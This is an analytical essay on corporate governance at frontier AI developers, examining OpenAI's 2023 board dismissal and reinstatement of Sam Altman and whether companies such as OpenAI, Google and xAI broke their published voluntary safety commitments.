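# Board Governance Failure and Broken Safety Commitments at AI Companies

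## Two kinds of self-restraint, and how their failures came to be told as one

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and a few others. For most of their history, no law specifically addressed the gravest risks of their models, and they responded to public concern mainly by restraining themselves. Some gave a board, or a body above the board, the power to overrule the chief executive for the sake of a public mission. Most also published promises about how they would test, secure and release their models.

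Critics argue that both kinds of restraint have failed, and they often make the two claims together. But the two kinds work differently, and a law that fixes one may do nothing for the other.

### Boards, nonprofit parents and public benefit corporations

A board of directors is the small group of people at the top of a company. In an ordinary company, the shareholders elect the directors. The directors hire and can dismiss the chief executive, and they approve the largest decisions, such as a merger or a new issue of shares. Most directors are part-time and have other jobs. They learn much of what they know about the company from its managers.

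A nonprofit has a board too, but no shareholders. Nobody owns it or can take its surplus as profit, and its directors must serve the purpose in its founding documents. If they don't, the charity regulator (usually the attorney general in US states) can take them to court. A nonprofit can also control a business by having the power to choose that business's directors, in which case it is called a nonprofit parent.

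A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose as well as shareholders' interests. Anthropic is one, and it also has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, designed for five trustees with no financial stake, which can appoint and remove four of the company's seven directors (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*). Under the terms of Anthropic's stock-market listing in November 2026, the founders keep 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, which lets them choose the other three directors.

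OpenAI's original arrangement was stranger. It was founded in 2015 as a nonprofit for the benefit of humanity. *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation* (Caputo, 2024) describes its move in 2019 to a "capped profit" structure to attract capital. Investors could put money into a subsidiary and earn a limited return, while the nonprofit's board stayed in charge. According to *Non-profit motives*, an article of November 2023, the directors represented "humanity" and not the investors, and would decide whether and when the company had reached artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI systems generally smarter than humans. A majority of the directors could add or remove members, and the board answered only to itself. Investors might prefer a quick profit to a safe technology later on, and the board could refuse because it had no duty to them. Three of the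 six directors were co-founders of OpenAI, including its chief executive, Sam Altman. The three outside directors were Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner.

OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023. Within days he had returned, and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving. OpenAI has since turned its business into a public benefit corporation under a nonprofit parent, the OpenAI Foundation. The foundation holds 26% of the equity and, according to Stokel-Walker, can still appoint and remove every director of the company.

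From this history critics draw the board claim: internal checks on a frontier developer's executives collapse when a conflict tests them.

Corporate lawyers had a version of this worry before they applied it to AI, and some of them think it is only half of the problem. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (2026), a post on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, gives the standard critique of "mission guardians", people with the power to put a company's purpose above its investors. The critique is that guardians will do too little, because they have no incentive to pursue the mission while founders, investors and employees with shares all pressure them. The post acknowledges that this can happen, but adds that guardians who answer to no investor may also do too much and damage the mission itself. It cites the boards of OpenAI and the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's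 as cases. This danger could explain why Anthropic's designers let a supermajority of investors fire the guardians. Anyone who holds the board claim would see the same provision as a way for investors to pressure the guardians.

### Published promises

A voluntary safety commitment is a public promise about safety that no law obliged the company to make. The best-known early set dates from July 2023, when the White House announced that seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) had agreed to eight commitments. The companies promised to:

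- have people inside and outside the company probe their models for dangerous behaviour before release;
- share information about risks with one another and with governments;
- protect the weights of unreleased models, the numbers that make up a trained system, from theft;
- make it easy for outsiders to find and report vulnerabilities;
- develop ways for users to recognise AI-generated sound and images;
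- publish reports on what their models can do and where they fall short;
- give priority to research on social harms such as bias and loss of privacy;
- build AI that helps with large problems such as disease and climate change.

An outsider can check some of these fairly easily, for example by looking for a report on a model. The last two are so broad that it is hard to say what would break them.

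Observers disagreed from the start over whether anyone could enforce the list. Wheeler (2023), a former chair of the Federal Communications Commission, saw grounds for optimism and described the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection and competition agency, as "charged with enforcing the commitments". An essay in Tech Policy Press called such promises "nothing more than a handshake agreement". The two descriptions are closer than they seem, because the FTC can act against a company that deceives consumers, which is a narrower power than making a company keep its promises.

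The Seoul commitments of May 2024 went further. At a summit hosted by the British and South Korean governments, sixteen companies agreed to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do when a model has them. The companies agreed to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable and to explain how they would stay below them. If no safeguard could keep a model below a threshold, they would not develop or deploy it. They also made a small governance commitment, which was to assign roles and resources inside the company to meet these safety commitments.

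OpenAI's Preparedness Framework shows how such a policy works in practice. In the version Caputo described in October 2024, a Preparedness Team tests models for dangerous capabilities in fields such as cybersecurity and biosecurity. The team reports to a Safety Advisory Group, which can recommend safeguards and decides whether to send a case to the company's leadership and the board. The leadership makes the decision, and the board can veto it or order a different one. In the 2026 arrangement, Stokel-Walker reports, the chief executive or someone he designates makes the release decision, while a Safety and Security Committee within the nonprofit can halt a release. The board is therefore the last step of the safety framework. This overlap between the two kinds of restraint partly explains why people tend to confuse them.

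The commitments claim is that frontier developers do not keep the safety promises they publish. The essay in Tech Policy Press bases this claim on the long record of private companies that wrote rules for themselves and then disregarded them. Its argument would be the same even if every one of those companies had an excellent board.

### How commentary joins them

Writers began to treat board failures and broken safety commitments as one problem almost immediately after Altman's dismissal and return. A month later, Rumman Chowdhury, in *How to Build Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, took the episode to show that companies cannot police themselves. The episode concerned a board, but "police themselves" covers everything a company does to restrain itself. An article in ProMarket (2024) asked, a sentence apart, who would keep a board from straying from its mission and who could enforce "the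 promise of a safe AGI". Stokel-Walker was still combining the two in November 2026, listing published commitments, independent directors and safety committees together and finding it unclear whether "they work".

This rests partly on a disputed fact. The ProMarket article attributed Altman's dismissal to safety concerns. If that were right, we could learn about both boards and safety practice from the same event. But an independent review found that a breakdown in trust, not worry about safety, prompted the decision. Toner also denied that a technical advance had frightened the directors, and blamed years in which Altman had withheld information from them (Fortune, 2024). On either account, we can learn a good deal about boards from the episode but very little about published promises.

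Toner and McCauley (2024) made the fullest case in a May article for *The Economist*, *AI firms mustn't govern themselves, say ex-members of OpenAI's board*. They ask whether a private company can serve both its shareholders and the wider world. When they joined OpenAI's board, they were cautiously optimistic that one could. The company had a public mission, the nonprofit kept control when outside money came in, and the board's mandate was to uphold the mission. They argue that if any company could have governed itself well, it was OpenAI, and that self-governance failed there. They conclude that self-governance "cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives" and that governments must start building regulation now.

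Nearly all the evidence in The Digital Speaker's *The Illusion of Self-Governance in AI and the Need for Regulation* concerns the board. Its summary lists the board's declining ability to uphold the mission, senior managers' complaints about Altman's leadership, and an internal investigation which concluded that his behaviour did not mandate removal. The article comes closest to safety practice where Toner and McCauley write that Altman's conduct had weakened the board's oversight of internal safety protocols and express concern about the departure of safety-minded staff after his return. Neither amounts to a broken public promise. The Seoul commitments were days old at the time, and the frameworks were not due for another nine months.

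So the conclusion is wider than the evidence. Inferring from a failed board that self-governance fails in general assumes that profit affects companies' promises as it affects their directors. That is quite plausible, and Toner has since argued something close to it. In a radio interview, WBOI's *OpenAI stops training latests models, citing safety concerns* (2026), she described the frontier developers as locked in a race. All of them will say they want to do it the right way, she said, but she questioned whether the public can trust them with "a competitor breathing down their neck". That pressure could motivate both failures, but the interview doesn't document an instance of either.

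The inference from OpenAI to other companies works only if OpenAI really was the best case. Toner and McCauley served on the board, but they were also parties to the dispute, and a sceptic could say that the board was simply poorly designed, with company insiders holding three of its six seats. Caputo leans towards this view. He would protect safety staff from removal, give them funding that does not depend on the company's growth, and have the board ratify their appointments. He still thinks some external regulation would be necessary.

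Nuclear power is a better counterexample. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, US nuclear firms founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, through which experts from each firm inspect the others. *There's precedent for regulating AI. Look to nuclear power* (2026), an L.A. Times op-ed by a member of the institute's advisory board, credits it with nearly five decades of improvement in safety and economic performance. Self-regulation can evidently coexist with a profit motive. However, the op-ed argues that industries regulate themselves because they fear disaster and government intervention, and its author doubts that the US government can still credibly threaten to intervene.

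In Washington in the autumn of 2026, President Trump and the heads of leading AI companies announced a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside audits. Wheeler (2026) had argued in September, in *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*, for ensuring that AI companies consider the public interest when they make decisions. In October, Wheeler (2026) objected in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* that the accord lets the companies define the scope and scale of their own oversight. A company that writes its own standard can follow it exactly and still do dangerous things, so this objection is different from the claim about boards and not quite the same as the claim about broken commitments. Wheeler and Levin (2024) had raised the same worry in *With AI, we need both competition and safety*, an article for the think tank Brookings, which predicted a "race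 to the bottom" without enforceable standards that apply to every firm.

Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC from 2021 to 2025, published an op-ed in *The New York Times* in the same weeks. Its argument does not involve boards, and its main evidence comes from social media. Around 2018 Meta began self-governance initiatives that she thinks served mostly to hold off government scrutiny, and jury trials later revealed that the company had concealed evidence of serious harm to children and teenagers. This evidence is closer to the claim about commitments, because it bears on whether a company's public assurances should be believed, but it concerns a different product. She was blunter on the radio, in WBOI's *Former federal regulator says existing laws already apply to AI* (2026), where she called the voluntary commitments "laughably toothless". Her complaint there is that nobody can punish a company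 for breaking them, which would be true even if no company had yet done so.

Toner returned to the subject in November 2026 on The Verge's podcast *Decoder*. Infobae's *Exdirectora de OpenAI advirtió que las empresas de IA usan esta tecnología* (2026) reports that she would vote to dismiss Altman again. She also thought that people are in a bad position if their hopes for the future depend on one person being trustworthy, so she favours different structures and a say for more people. This is a more developed version of the board claim, with more emphasis on structure than on Altman. It includes no specific evidence about published safety promises.

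Even for a reader who accepts both claims, it is still unclear what to ask a legislature for, and the critics propose different things. Khan would begin with existing laws on product liability, negligence and consumer protection, and then have Congress consider mandatory testing, independent supervision and breaking up the largest companies. Wheeler (2024), in *Licensing AI is not the answer*, rejected licences as impractical and anti-competitive but wanted binding standards and a dedicated regulator. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, list other proposals, including support for independent evaluations and an industry body modelled on the one that oversees US stockbrokers. They prefer a new expert agency. The companies are asking for regulation too, though an L.A. Times column, *Of course the government should regulate AI* (2026),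 suggests that they may want only the kind they have designed.

These proposals address different problems. Product liability lets an injured customer sue for damages, but it does not help a director obtain test results that a chief executive has withheld. A rule reserving board seats for independent directors might get those results to the board, but the company could still ignore its published safety framework without legal penalty.

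## What counts as a board governance failure

A board governance failure happens when a board with formal authority over executives cannot inform itself, decide independently, or make its decision hold. A board that exists to check a chief executive therefore needs four things:

- information, meaning that directors learn the important facts about the company in time to act on them, including facts the chief executive would rather they didn't know;
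- independence, meaning that a majority of directors can vote against the chief executive without risking their own seats, jobs or money;
- authority to dismiss, meaning that the company's founding documents let the board remove the chief executive without anyone else's consent;
- the ability to make a dismissal hold, meaning that some weeks later the chief executive is still gone and the board still controls a working company.

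Directors could always keep a chief executive out by letting the company fall apart, but they would then have nothing left to govern. The definition therefore includes control of a working company.

Information is the hardest of these for part-time directors to secure. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, explained why to the jury in *Musk v. Altman*, the lawsuit that Elon Musk brought against OpenAI and lost (KTVU, *Live updates*). He testified that a nonprofit's board oversees the officers who manage the organisation, so it has to rely on their reports (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). Musk's lawyers had paid Schizer at least $300,000 by his own estimate, but this part of his testimony is standard.

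### Bad decisions, and boards without power

Boards also make ordinary mistakes that are not governance failures. Suppose that directors have full reports, owe the chief executive nothing, and decide after careful discussion to keep the chief executive, who then ruins the company. Nothing prevented them from making a better decision, so a law that gave them more information or more votes would not have helped.

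In practice, a board's bad decisions are hard to distinguish from problems with its position, because directors who never asked for a document end up as ignorant as directors who asked and got a false answer. A reasonable test is whether diligent directors in the same seats would have obtained the document. If so, the board decided badly. If not, something was wrong with the board's position, and replacing the directors would not fix it.

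Some boards never had the power to check the chief executive. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg holds most of the shareholder votes and can replace directors who oppose him. If he ignores their advice, the arrangement is working as he designed it. One can object to that design, but this isn't a board governance failure, because the board never had the power to stop him. Only companies that gave their boards real authority can provide evidence of such failures. OpenAI in 2023 is the clearest example, since nobody seriously disputes that its board could dismiss Sam Altman.

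### The case against Altman

On 17 November 2023 the board dismissed Altman as chief executive and removed Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, as chairman of the board. In its announcement, OpenAI (2023) gave one reason, which was that Altman "was not consistently candid" with the directors and that this hindered them in carrying out their responsibilities. The directors had reached this conclusion after a "deliberative review process", but they gave no examples.

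OpenAI's board was less independent than it looked. The announcement said that a majority of the board was independent, which was true of the four directors who remained but not of the previous six. Outside directors had held only three of those six seats, which left the board one vote short of independence by the strict standard. To dismiss Altman, they needed the vote of an insider, Ilya Sutskever, who was a co-founder and the company's chief scientist. Sutskever had been thinking about his concerns with Altman's leadership for about a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. He said under oath that removal had not been feasible until a series of departures left a board whose majority was not obviously friendly to Altman.

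The directors said more about their reasons at the 2026 trial. McCauley testified by video that the nonprofit structure depended on the company's leaders keeping the board informed, and that the directors came to have "real doubts" about whether they could trust what Altman told them. The Mendocino Voice reports her concerns that he resisted oversight and lied, and that senior managers had complained. She described repeated crises that she traced to his behaviour, and growing doubts about whether the nonprofit's board was exercising meaningful oversight of the for-profit business at a time when she expected the stakes for AI safety to rise.

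*Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reports that Toner gave a similar account, testifying that no single event caused the dismissal. She said the directors saw a "pattern of behavior" related to Altman's candour and his resistance to oversight, and began to consider removing him after Sutskever confided his own worries. Altman told the same court that he disagreed with the witnesses who had portrayed him as dishonest.

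An outsider can do little with a pattern. The specific allegations are easier to assess, and there are fewer of them:

- Shivon Zilis, a former director, testified that the board "voiced extreme concern" about the release of ChatGPT without any communication to the board, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026). Zilis works for Musk's company Neuralink and has four children with him.
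- Toner alleged in 2024 that Altman had several times given the directors inaccurate information about the company's formal safety processes, so that they could not know how well those processes worked. Fortune (2024) printed OpenAI's reply, which expressed disappointment that she kept returning to the subject and did not address the detail.
- Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, testified that Altman had told her something false about a new model. As Peters (2026), in *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*, reports, he said the legal department had decided that the model did not need to go through the deployment safety board, an internal group that reviewed models before release. When a lawyer asked whether Altman had been telling the truth, she answered "no", Dupré (2026), in *Under Threat of Perjury*, adds.

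TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* adds the release of GPT-4 in India to the board's list of warning signs.

Murati's example concerns a statement to an executive rather than a director, but it still bears on the board because directors would have heard about safety reviews from executives like her. If she could not get a straight answer about who had cleared a model, a director who attended occasional meetings had little chance of getting one. Even honest reports would have had limits. Lopatto (2026), who covered the trial for The Verge, summarises Toner's testimony that building AI models is closer to alchemy than to chemistry, that there is no clear-cut way to test for safety, and that the safety board's methods only gradually became "somewhat less slapdash".

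### The reversal

A board relies on executives to carry out its decisions. This board made Murati interim chief executive, but she quickly began trying to bring Altman back, and the directors replaced her with Emmett Shear, a former chief executive of the streaming site Twitch, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026), a Chinese report that relays Bloomberg. McCauley testified that she and other directors also heard reports that Altman and Brockman were calling employees and telling them there had been "an evil coup".

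According to Eastern Eye's *Mira Murati claims Sam Altman fostered rivalry among OpenAI executives*, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, publicly offered to hire Altman and any staff who left with him. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees then threatened in a signed letter to resign and follow Altman to Microsoft. They wanted every current director to leave. Many also had money at stake because a sale of employees' shares to outside investors was pending when the board acted.

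Sutskever also signed the letter. According to Ortutay and O'Brien, he testified that he changed sides to try to keep the company from being destroyed. On 21 November the board agreed to take Altman back. Toner and McCauley left the board, D'Angelo stayed, and Bret Taylor and Larry Summers joined. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI at the time, told the court she had worried that the new directors lacked their predecessors' experience with safety.

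In December a special committee of the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to review the dismissal. Its lawyers conducted dozens of interviews and examined more than 30,000 documents, according to the summary that OpenAI published in March 2024. They found that the old board dismissed Altman because trust between them had broken down, not because of concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, the company's finances, or its statements to investors, customers or business partners. They concluded that the board had acted within its "broad discretion", but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

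Fortune (2024) took this to mean that the board should not have dismissed him, which goes too far because conduct can justify a dismissal without requiring one.

The lawyers ruled out concern about a dangerous product as the cause of Altman's firing, but not concern about whether he was telling the directors the truth on subjects that included safety. Toner's allegation is of the second kind. A director can lose confidence in a chief executive who misreports safety procedures without believing that any particular model is unsafe. Her account is therefore compatible with the lawyers' finding, although OpenAI cited the review as if it refuted her allegation.

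OpenAI never published the full report, as OODA Loop (2024) noted at the time. The lawyers concluded that the announcement of 17 November had accurately recounted the directors' decision and their reasons for it, but the summary contains no finding on the central factual question of whether Altman had misled the directors.

### How exit defeats legal authority

The board had formally won on 17 November, since it controlled OpenAI's name, contracts and models, and no investor could outvote it. But it could not stop employees from leaving.

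Microsoft was unusually well placed to hire the OpenAI staff who were now offering to join it. It had invested more than $13 billion in OpenAI since 2019, supplied the computing power for OpenAI's models, and had the right to use OpenAI's technology in its own products, according to Antena 3's *Dezvăluiri din interiorul OpenAI în procesul lui Elon Musk cu Sam Altman*, a Romanian report based on Forbes.

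Seven hundred of OpenAI's 770 employees, about 91%, signed the letter. If they had all left, at most 70 people would have remained to run the company. Signing a letter is much easier than leaving a job, and some signatories were surely bluffing or going along with their colleagues. But the board's position was weak even if most of them would have stayed. OpenAI would have lost 350 people, or 45% of its staff, if half of the signatories had left, and about 230, or 30%, if a third had. A company might survive a loss of 30% if it fell evenly across departments, but it probably could not go on training frontier models if the people who left were mostly researchers. Murati testified that she feared losing researchers to Google DeepMind and to Musk's company xAI, and that rallying staff around Microsoft and Salesforce was part of her plan to hold OpenAI together.

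A threat to resign also gets stronger as more employees join it. An employee who resigns alone gives up a good job, and the company carries on without them. Once nine in ten colleagues have said they will leave, staying becomes the riskier choice, because the company may not exist in a month. Nadella's offer removed most of the remaining risk of leaving, since people could expect to do similar work with the same colleagues. The count is therefore poor evidence that 91% of the staff thought Altman honest or the directors wrong, but much better evidence that the directors had to take the threat seriously.

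A nonprofit board might be less vulnerable than an ordinary one to the threat of a mass departure. Directors of an ordinary company give way because the departure would wipe out the shareholders' investment, but OpenAI's directors had no duty to protect investors. Sutskever testified that executives warned the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. He recalled Toner replying that it would be consistent. Sutskever disagreed with her in the circumstances, but her position is coherent, because a charity devoted to safe AI could prefer having no company to having a dangerous one.

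If OpenAI's employees had left, they would have built similar models at Microsoft, whose directors answer to shareholders and over whom OpenAI's nonprofit had no power. By holding firm, OpenAI's directors risked losing the control they were trying to exercise, whereas if they gave way, a nonprofit would at least still have the right to appoint OpenAI's board. On this view, a public mission gave the directors very little extra protection against the employees' threat to leave, and may even have given them a reason to yield.

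Leaving gives staff less power over a board if no rival can hire hundreds of people at once, if a partner's licence to the technology ends when the staff move, or if the staff believe the board. Directors have some control over whether staff believe them, whatever a competitor may offer. Murati wanted Altman to remain chief executive and pressed the directors for a fuller justification, Khaleej Times reports, and she later criticised them for not following a trustworthy process.

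### Pressure, inexperience, or a partial account

Commercial pressure seems to explain only part of the board's defeat in November 2023. Toner and McCauley argued roughly that it defeated a sound board in their 2024 article for *The Economist*, and Microsoft's offer, the value of the employees' shares and the speed of the reversal all support this view. But the pressure reached the board through employees, and money was not their only motive. Murati shared many of the directors' complaints and still wanted Altman back because she thought the company was at "catastrophic risk of falling apart". It is also hard to call the board sound, because on McCauley's own account the directors could not trust the information they were getting, a problem that came before any threat to resign.

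A second possibility is that inexperienced directors mishandled a case they could have won. The WilmerHale lawyers found that the board had acted on a shortened timetable, without notifying key stakeholders, conducting a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond. This is hard to reconcile with the "deliberative review process" described in the announcement. The lawyers also found that the directors had expected the dismissal to ease the company's management problems and had not foreseen that it would destabilise the company. Sutskever said under oath that the process was rushed because the board was inexperienced in board matters, and that he had not expected employees to feel strongly either way. Murati, according to Financial Express' *‘My concern with Sam was…’*, blamed the directors' handling of the dismissal for "complete and utter chaos".

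The directors had a reason for some of their haste. Sutskever sent his 52-page memo making the case against Altman only to the outside directors. He testified that if Altman had learned of their discussions, Altman "would just find a way to make them disappear". Directors who believe that a popular chief executive is deceiving them have reason not to warn him. But the need for secrecy does not explain why they failed to check the memo with the people it named, some of whom Sutskever had not spoken to himself, or why they gave the staff no examples after the dismissal, when Altman already knew.

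The directors' account may also be partial. They were parties to the dispute, Altman denies the central charge, and the WilmerHale lawyers, who saw far more documents than the public has, did not think his conduct required his removal. Sutskever's memo and Murati's testimony, which support the directors, are not fully independent of each other. Sutskever said that most or all of the screenshots in the memo came from Murati, and he accepted much of what she told him without checking it. Field (2026), in *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*, thought that Murati's documents mostly confused her own story. Murati now runs a competitor to OpenAI, but she helped to bring Altman back and described her complaints as being about management, so she had no obvious wish to vindicate the people who dismissed him. The WilmerHale review was not wholly detached either,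 because the committee that commissioned it belonged to the board that came in with Altman's return.

Whether the dismissal failed because of outside pressure or the directors' inexperience matters most for the claim about board governance. If a competent board could have made the dismissal hold, then OpenAI's directors merely decided badly, and critics of self-governance lose their best example. If no board could have done so, the fault lay in the board's position. The second explanation is more likely. Better preparation would probably have reduced the number of signatures, but Microsoft would still have had the computers, the licence and a motive to hire, and losing a few hundred researchers would have been enough to undo the dismissal. We can't tell from one case how much difference preparation would have made. It seems fair to count November 2023 as a board governance failure in which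 the directors' mistakes made a weak position worse.

The evidence about whether the board had adequate information also suggests a governance failure, but it is less certain. If the directors' testimony is broadly right, the board had failed to get the information it needed well before it dismissed Altman. If Altman's account is right, the directors had adequate information and misjudged him. Either way, the board failed to make the dismissal last.

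### The safety promises in force that month

Frontier developers had published fewer promises by November 2023 than they have now. OpenAI had its 2018 Charter, a statement of principles about building AGI for everyone's benefit. In July 2023 it had joined the White House commitments and promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured to research on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. It had no safety framework in the later sense until it published the first version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, after Altman's return.

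The only public commitment mentioned in the announcement of Altman's dismissal was the Charter, and only to affirm the board's duty to preserve the Charter's principles. The directors did not accuse Altman of breaking a public promise. Being less than candid with the board may be a serious wrong, but it doesn't contradict anything OpenAI had promised the public about testing or releasing models. OpenAI released ChatGPT without telling the board, but this could not have breached the White House commitments, which were made about eight months later.

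The allegation about the deployment safety board comes closest to a broken safety commitment. Musk's lawyer contended that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo, a model announced in November 2023, without a safety review. Assuming the lawyer would prove this, Schizer told the jury that no board could accept such conduct, even if the model turned out to be safe. But OpenAI had promised internal and external testing before release, not approval by a particular internal committee, so a model could miss that committee and still receive the promised testing. Murati testified that Altman had misstated what the lawyers decided, which does not establish that the model escaped review. Sutskever had raised the matter in his memo, but when OpenAI's lawyer asked him whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the safety board, he said he did not know.

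## What counts as a broken safety commitment

A breach is conduct that contradicts a commitment in force at the time. Anyone who alleges one, over GPT-4 Turbo or any other model, has to show that:

- the company had made the promise and had not yet withdrawn or replaced it;
- the promise was definite enough for a fair reader to say beforehand what would break it;
- the company did something that the promise ruled out, or left undone something that it required.

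Motive doesn't matter here. A company can break a promise through an oversight, and it can keep one to the letter in bad faith.

A company breaks a safety commitment only if the commitment was in force at the time and covered the model in question. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) identifies nine policy files that developers replaced at the same web address or under the same version label, so two people citing the same policy may be reading different texts. The models a commitment covers can also change. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the July 2023 commitments applied only to models more powerful than the industry's best at the time. When eight more companies signed in September, the White House changed this to models more powerful than the signatory's own best. Under the July wording, a company could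 release an untested model without breaking its commitment if the model was no more powerful than the industry's best.

### Late, vague and hidden performance

Companies can disappoint people who relied on their promises without clearly breaking them, for example by fulfilling them late. xAI missed the February 2025 deadline for publishing a safety framework under the Seoul commitments. It published a draft that month that was mostly placeholders, and a fuller version in August, according to Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article for the Midas Project, a nonprofit that tracks and criticises AI companies' policies.

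How much a delay matters depends on what the company does in the meantime. In July 2025 xAI released a new model, Grok 4, without a model card, a public document that describes what a model can do and how its developer tested it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) cites this as a failure to follow through, because xAI had committed in its framework to share evaluation results. xAI could answer that the framework was still a draft and not yet a promise, but this would be a poor defence because the final version was already five months late.

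Other promises are too vague to break. In the White House commitments, companies "commit generally" to protecting children. Wang and colleagues gave Meta credit for this because it works with two child-protection organisations, but noted that encryption on its platforms prevents detection of child sexual exploitation. Someone could use these facts to argue either that Meta kept the promise or that it broke it, and the wording is too general to settle the question.

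The companies also promised incentives for outsiders who find and report vulnerabilities. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher quoted in Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, thought a reward scheme arguably complies even if it excludes many problems with models. The schemes at Google, Microsoft and Meta excluded jailbreaks, tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards. It is more sensible to criticise these companies for promising too little than for breaking the promise. A company with no reward scheme at all would still have broken it, even though the promise was vague.

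Finally, a company may keep a promise in ways that outsiders can't see. All the White House signatories promised to protect unreleased model weights from theft. A company that says nothing about its security may have excellent security or none, and it has a good reason to stay silent, since a detailed account would help thieves. Outsiders can't tell from its silence whether it kept the promise.

### OpenAI's pledge of computing power

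In July 2023, OpenAI announced a research team called Superalignment, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, and pledged "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Compute means processing power, which comes mostly from specialised chips. In May 2024, Sutskever and Leike both left, and OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25 people.

Days afterwards, Kahn (2024) reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that the team had never received anything close to 20%, citing half a dozen people familiar with its work. They said that the team's quarterly computing budgets were far below the promised level and that managers routinely refused its requests for extra capacity between budgets. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, passed on the refusals, and Mira Murati was among those involved in the decisions. Leike had written publicly that his team was sometimes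 "struggling for compute". Five of the sources said the shortage worsened after the fight over Altman's dismissal in November 2023, while another said it had existed from the start.

Kahn's sources spoke anonymously because they feared for their jobs or their shares in the company, but there were several of them, and Leike made a similar complaint under his own name. So it seems safe to accept that the team got much less than it expected. It is harder to say whether OpenAI broke its promise, because nobody had settled how to count the 20%. One of the sources said the team never learned whether it would get 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% a year at first and most of the total at the end.

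These readings imply very different obligations in the first year. Suppose OpenAI had secured 1,000 units of compute by July 2023. If the team was to have 20% every year, OpenAI owed it 200 units in the first year. If OpenAI could spread the 20% evenly over four years, it owed 50. If it could start at 1%, it owed 10. A team that received 40 units in its first year would be 160 short on the first reading, 10 short on the second, and 30 ahead on the third. Kahn's sources established that the team's share was far below 20%, which rules out compliance only on the first reading.

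OpenAI did not respond to Kahn. That summer, answering questions from US senators, it wrote that the commitment "was always intended to apply to safety efforts happening across our company", not to one team, and that the company was still upholding it. The original announcement gives some support to this broader reading. OpenAI had called the new team its "chief basic research bet", but said it expected many teams to contribute.

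OpenAI's letter to the senators also widened the promise. In 2023 the company had pledged the compute to superintelligence alignment, meaning research on controlling systems that did not yet exist, but the letter broadened this to AI safety in general. Work on getting ChatGPT to refuse dangerous requests would count as AI safety but hardly as superintelligence alignment. A company as large as OpenAI could plausibly attribute 20% of its 2023 compute to safety work if it can decide which work qualifies.

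The four years don't end until July 2027, so on the literal wording OpenAI still has time. Contract lawyers call it anticipatory breach when one side makes clear before the deadline that it will not perform. Disbanding the team that was the "chief bet" looks like such a signal, but OpenAI denies this. The pledge also becomes a smaller share of OpenAI's compute every year, because the 20% refers to what the company had secured by July 2023. If OpenAI now had ten times as much compute, the whole pledge would come to 2% of one year's supply.

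OpenAI probably broke the promise its researchers thought it had made, but nobody has shown that it broke its written promise. OpenAI's records of how much computing power each project used would settle most of the dispute.

### Google's late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and described it as its most intelligent model. It did not publish a model card until 16 April, 22 days later. That version was only a few pages long, and critics complained that it contained little about tests for dangerous capabilities. Google published a fuller version at the end of April.

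Companies had made two promises relevant to the delay. In the White House commitments, they promised to publish reports "for all new significant model public releases within scope", including their safety evaluations. At Seoul, they agreed to provide "public transparency" on how they were implementing their commitments, except where this would increase risk or reveal commercially sensitive information to a degree disproportionate to the benefit.

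Google explained in early April that the release was experimental. Tulsee Doshi, its head of product for Gemini, told TechCrunch that the company had already tested the model internally and would publish a model card when the model became generally available. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, accusing Google of violating the Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was fulfilling them and that its models went through rigorous checks, including by outside testers.

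Both promises were in force, and a model that Google advertised as its best was a significant release by any ordinary standard. The "experimental" label is a weak defense, because the White House wording concerns public releases and has no exception for experimental ones, and Google's paying subscribers could use the model from the first day.

The accusation is weaker on timing, because neither promise includes a deadline. Critics can fairly argue that a promise to report on releases implies a report at release, since a safety report is most useful when people start to use a model, but Google never explicitly agreed to that. The delay looks like late performance of a promise with an implied date. It would have been a breach if the promise had included the words "on the day of release". Whether the first, short model card was good enough to count as the promised report is a separate dispute,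 and the Seoul wording is too loose to settle it.

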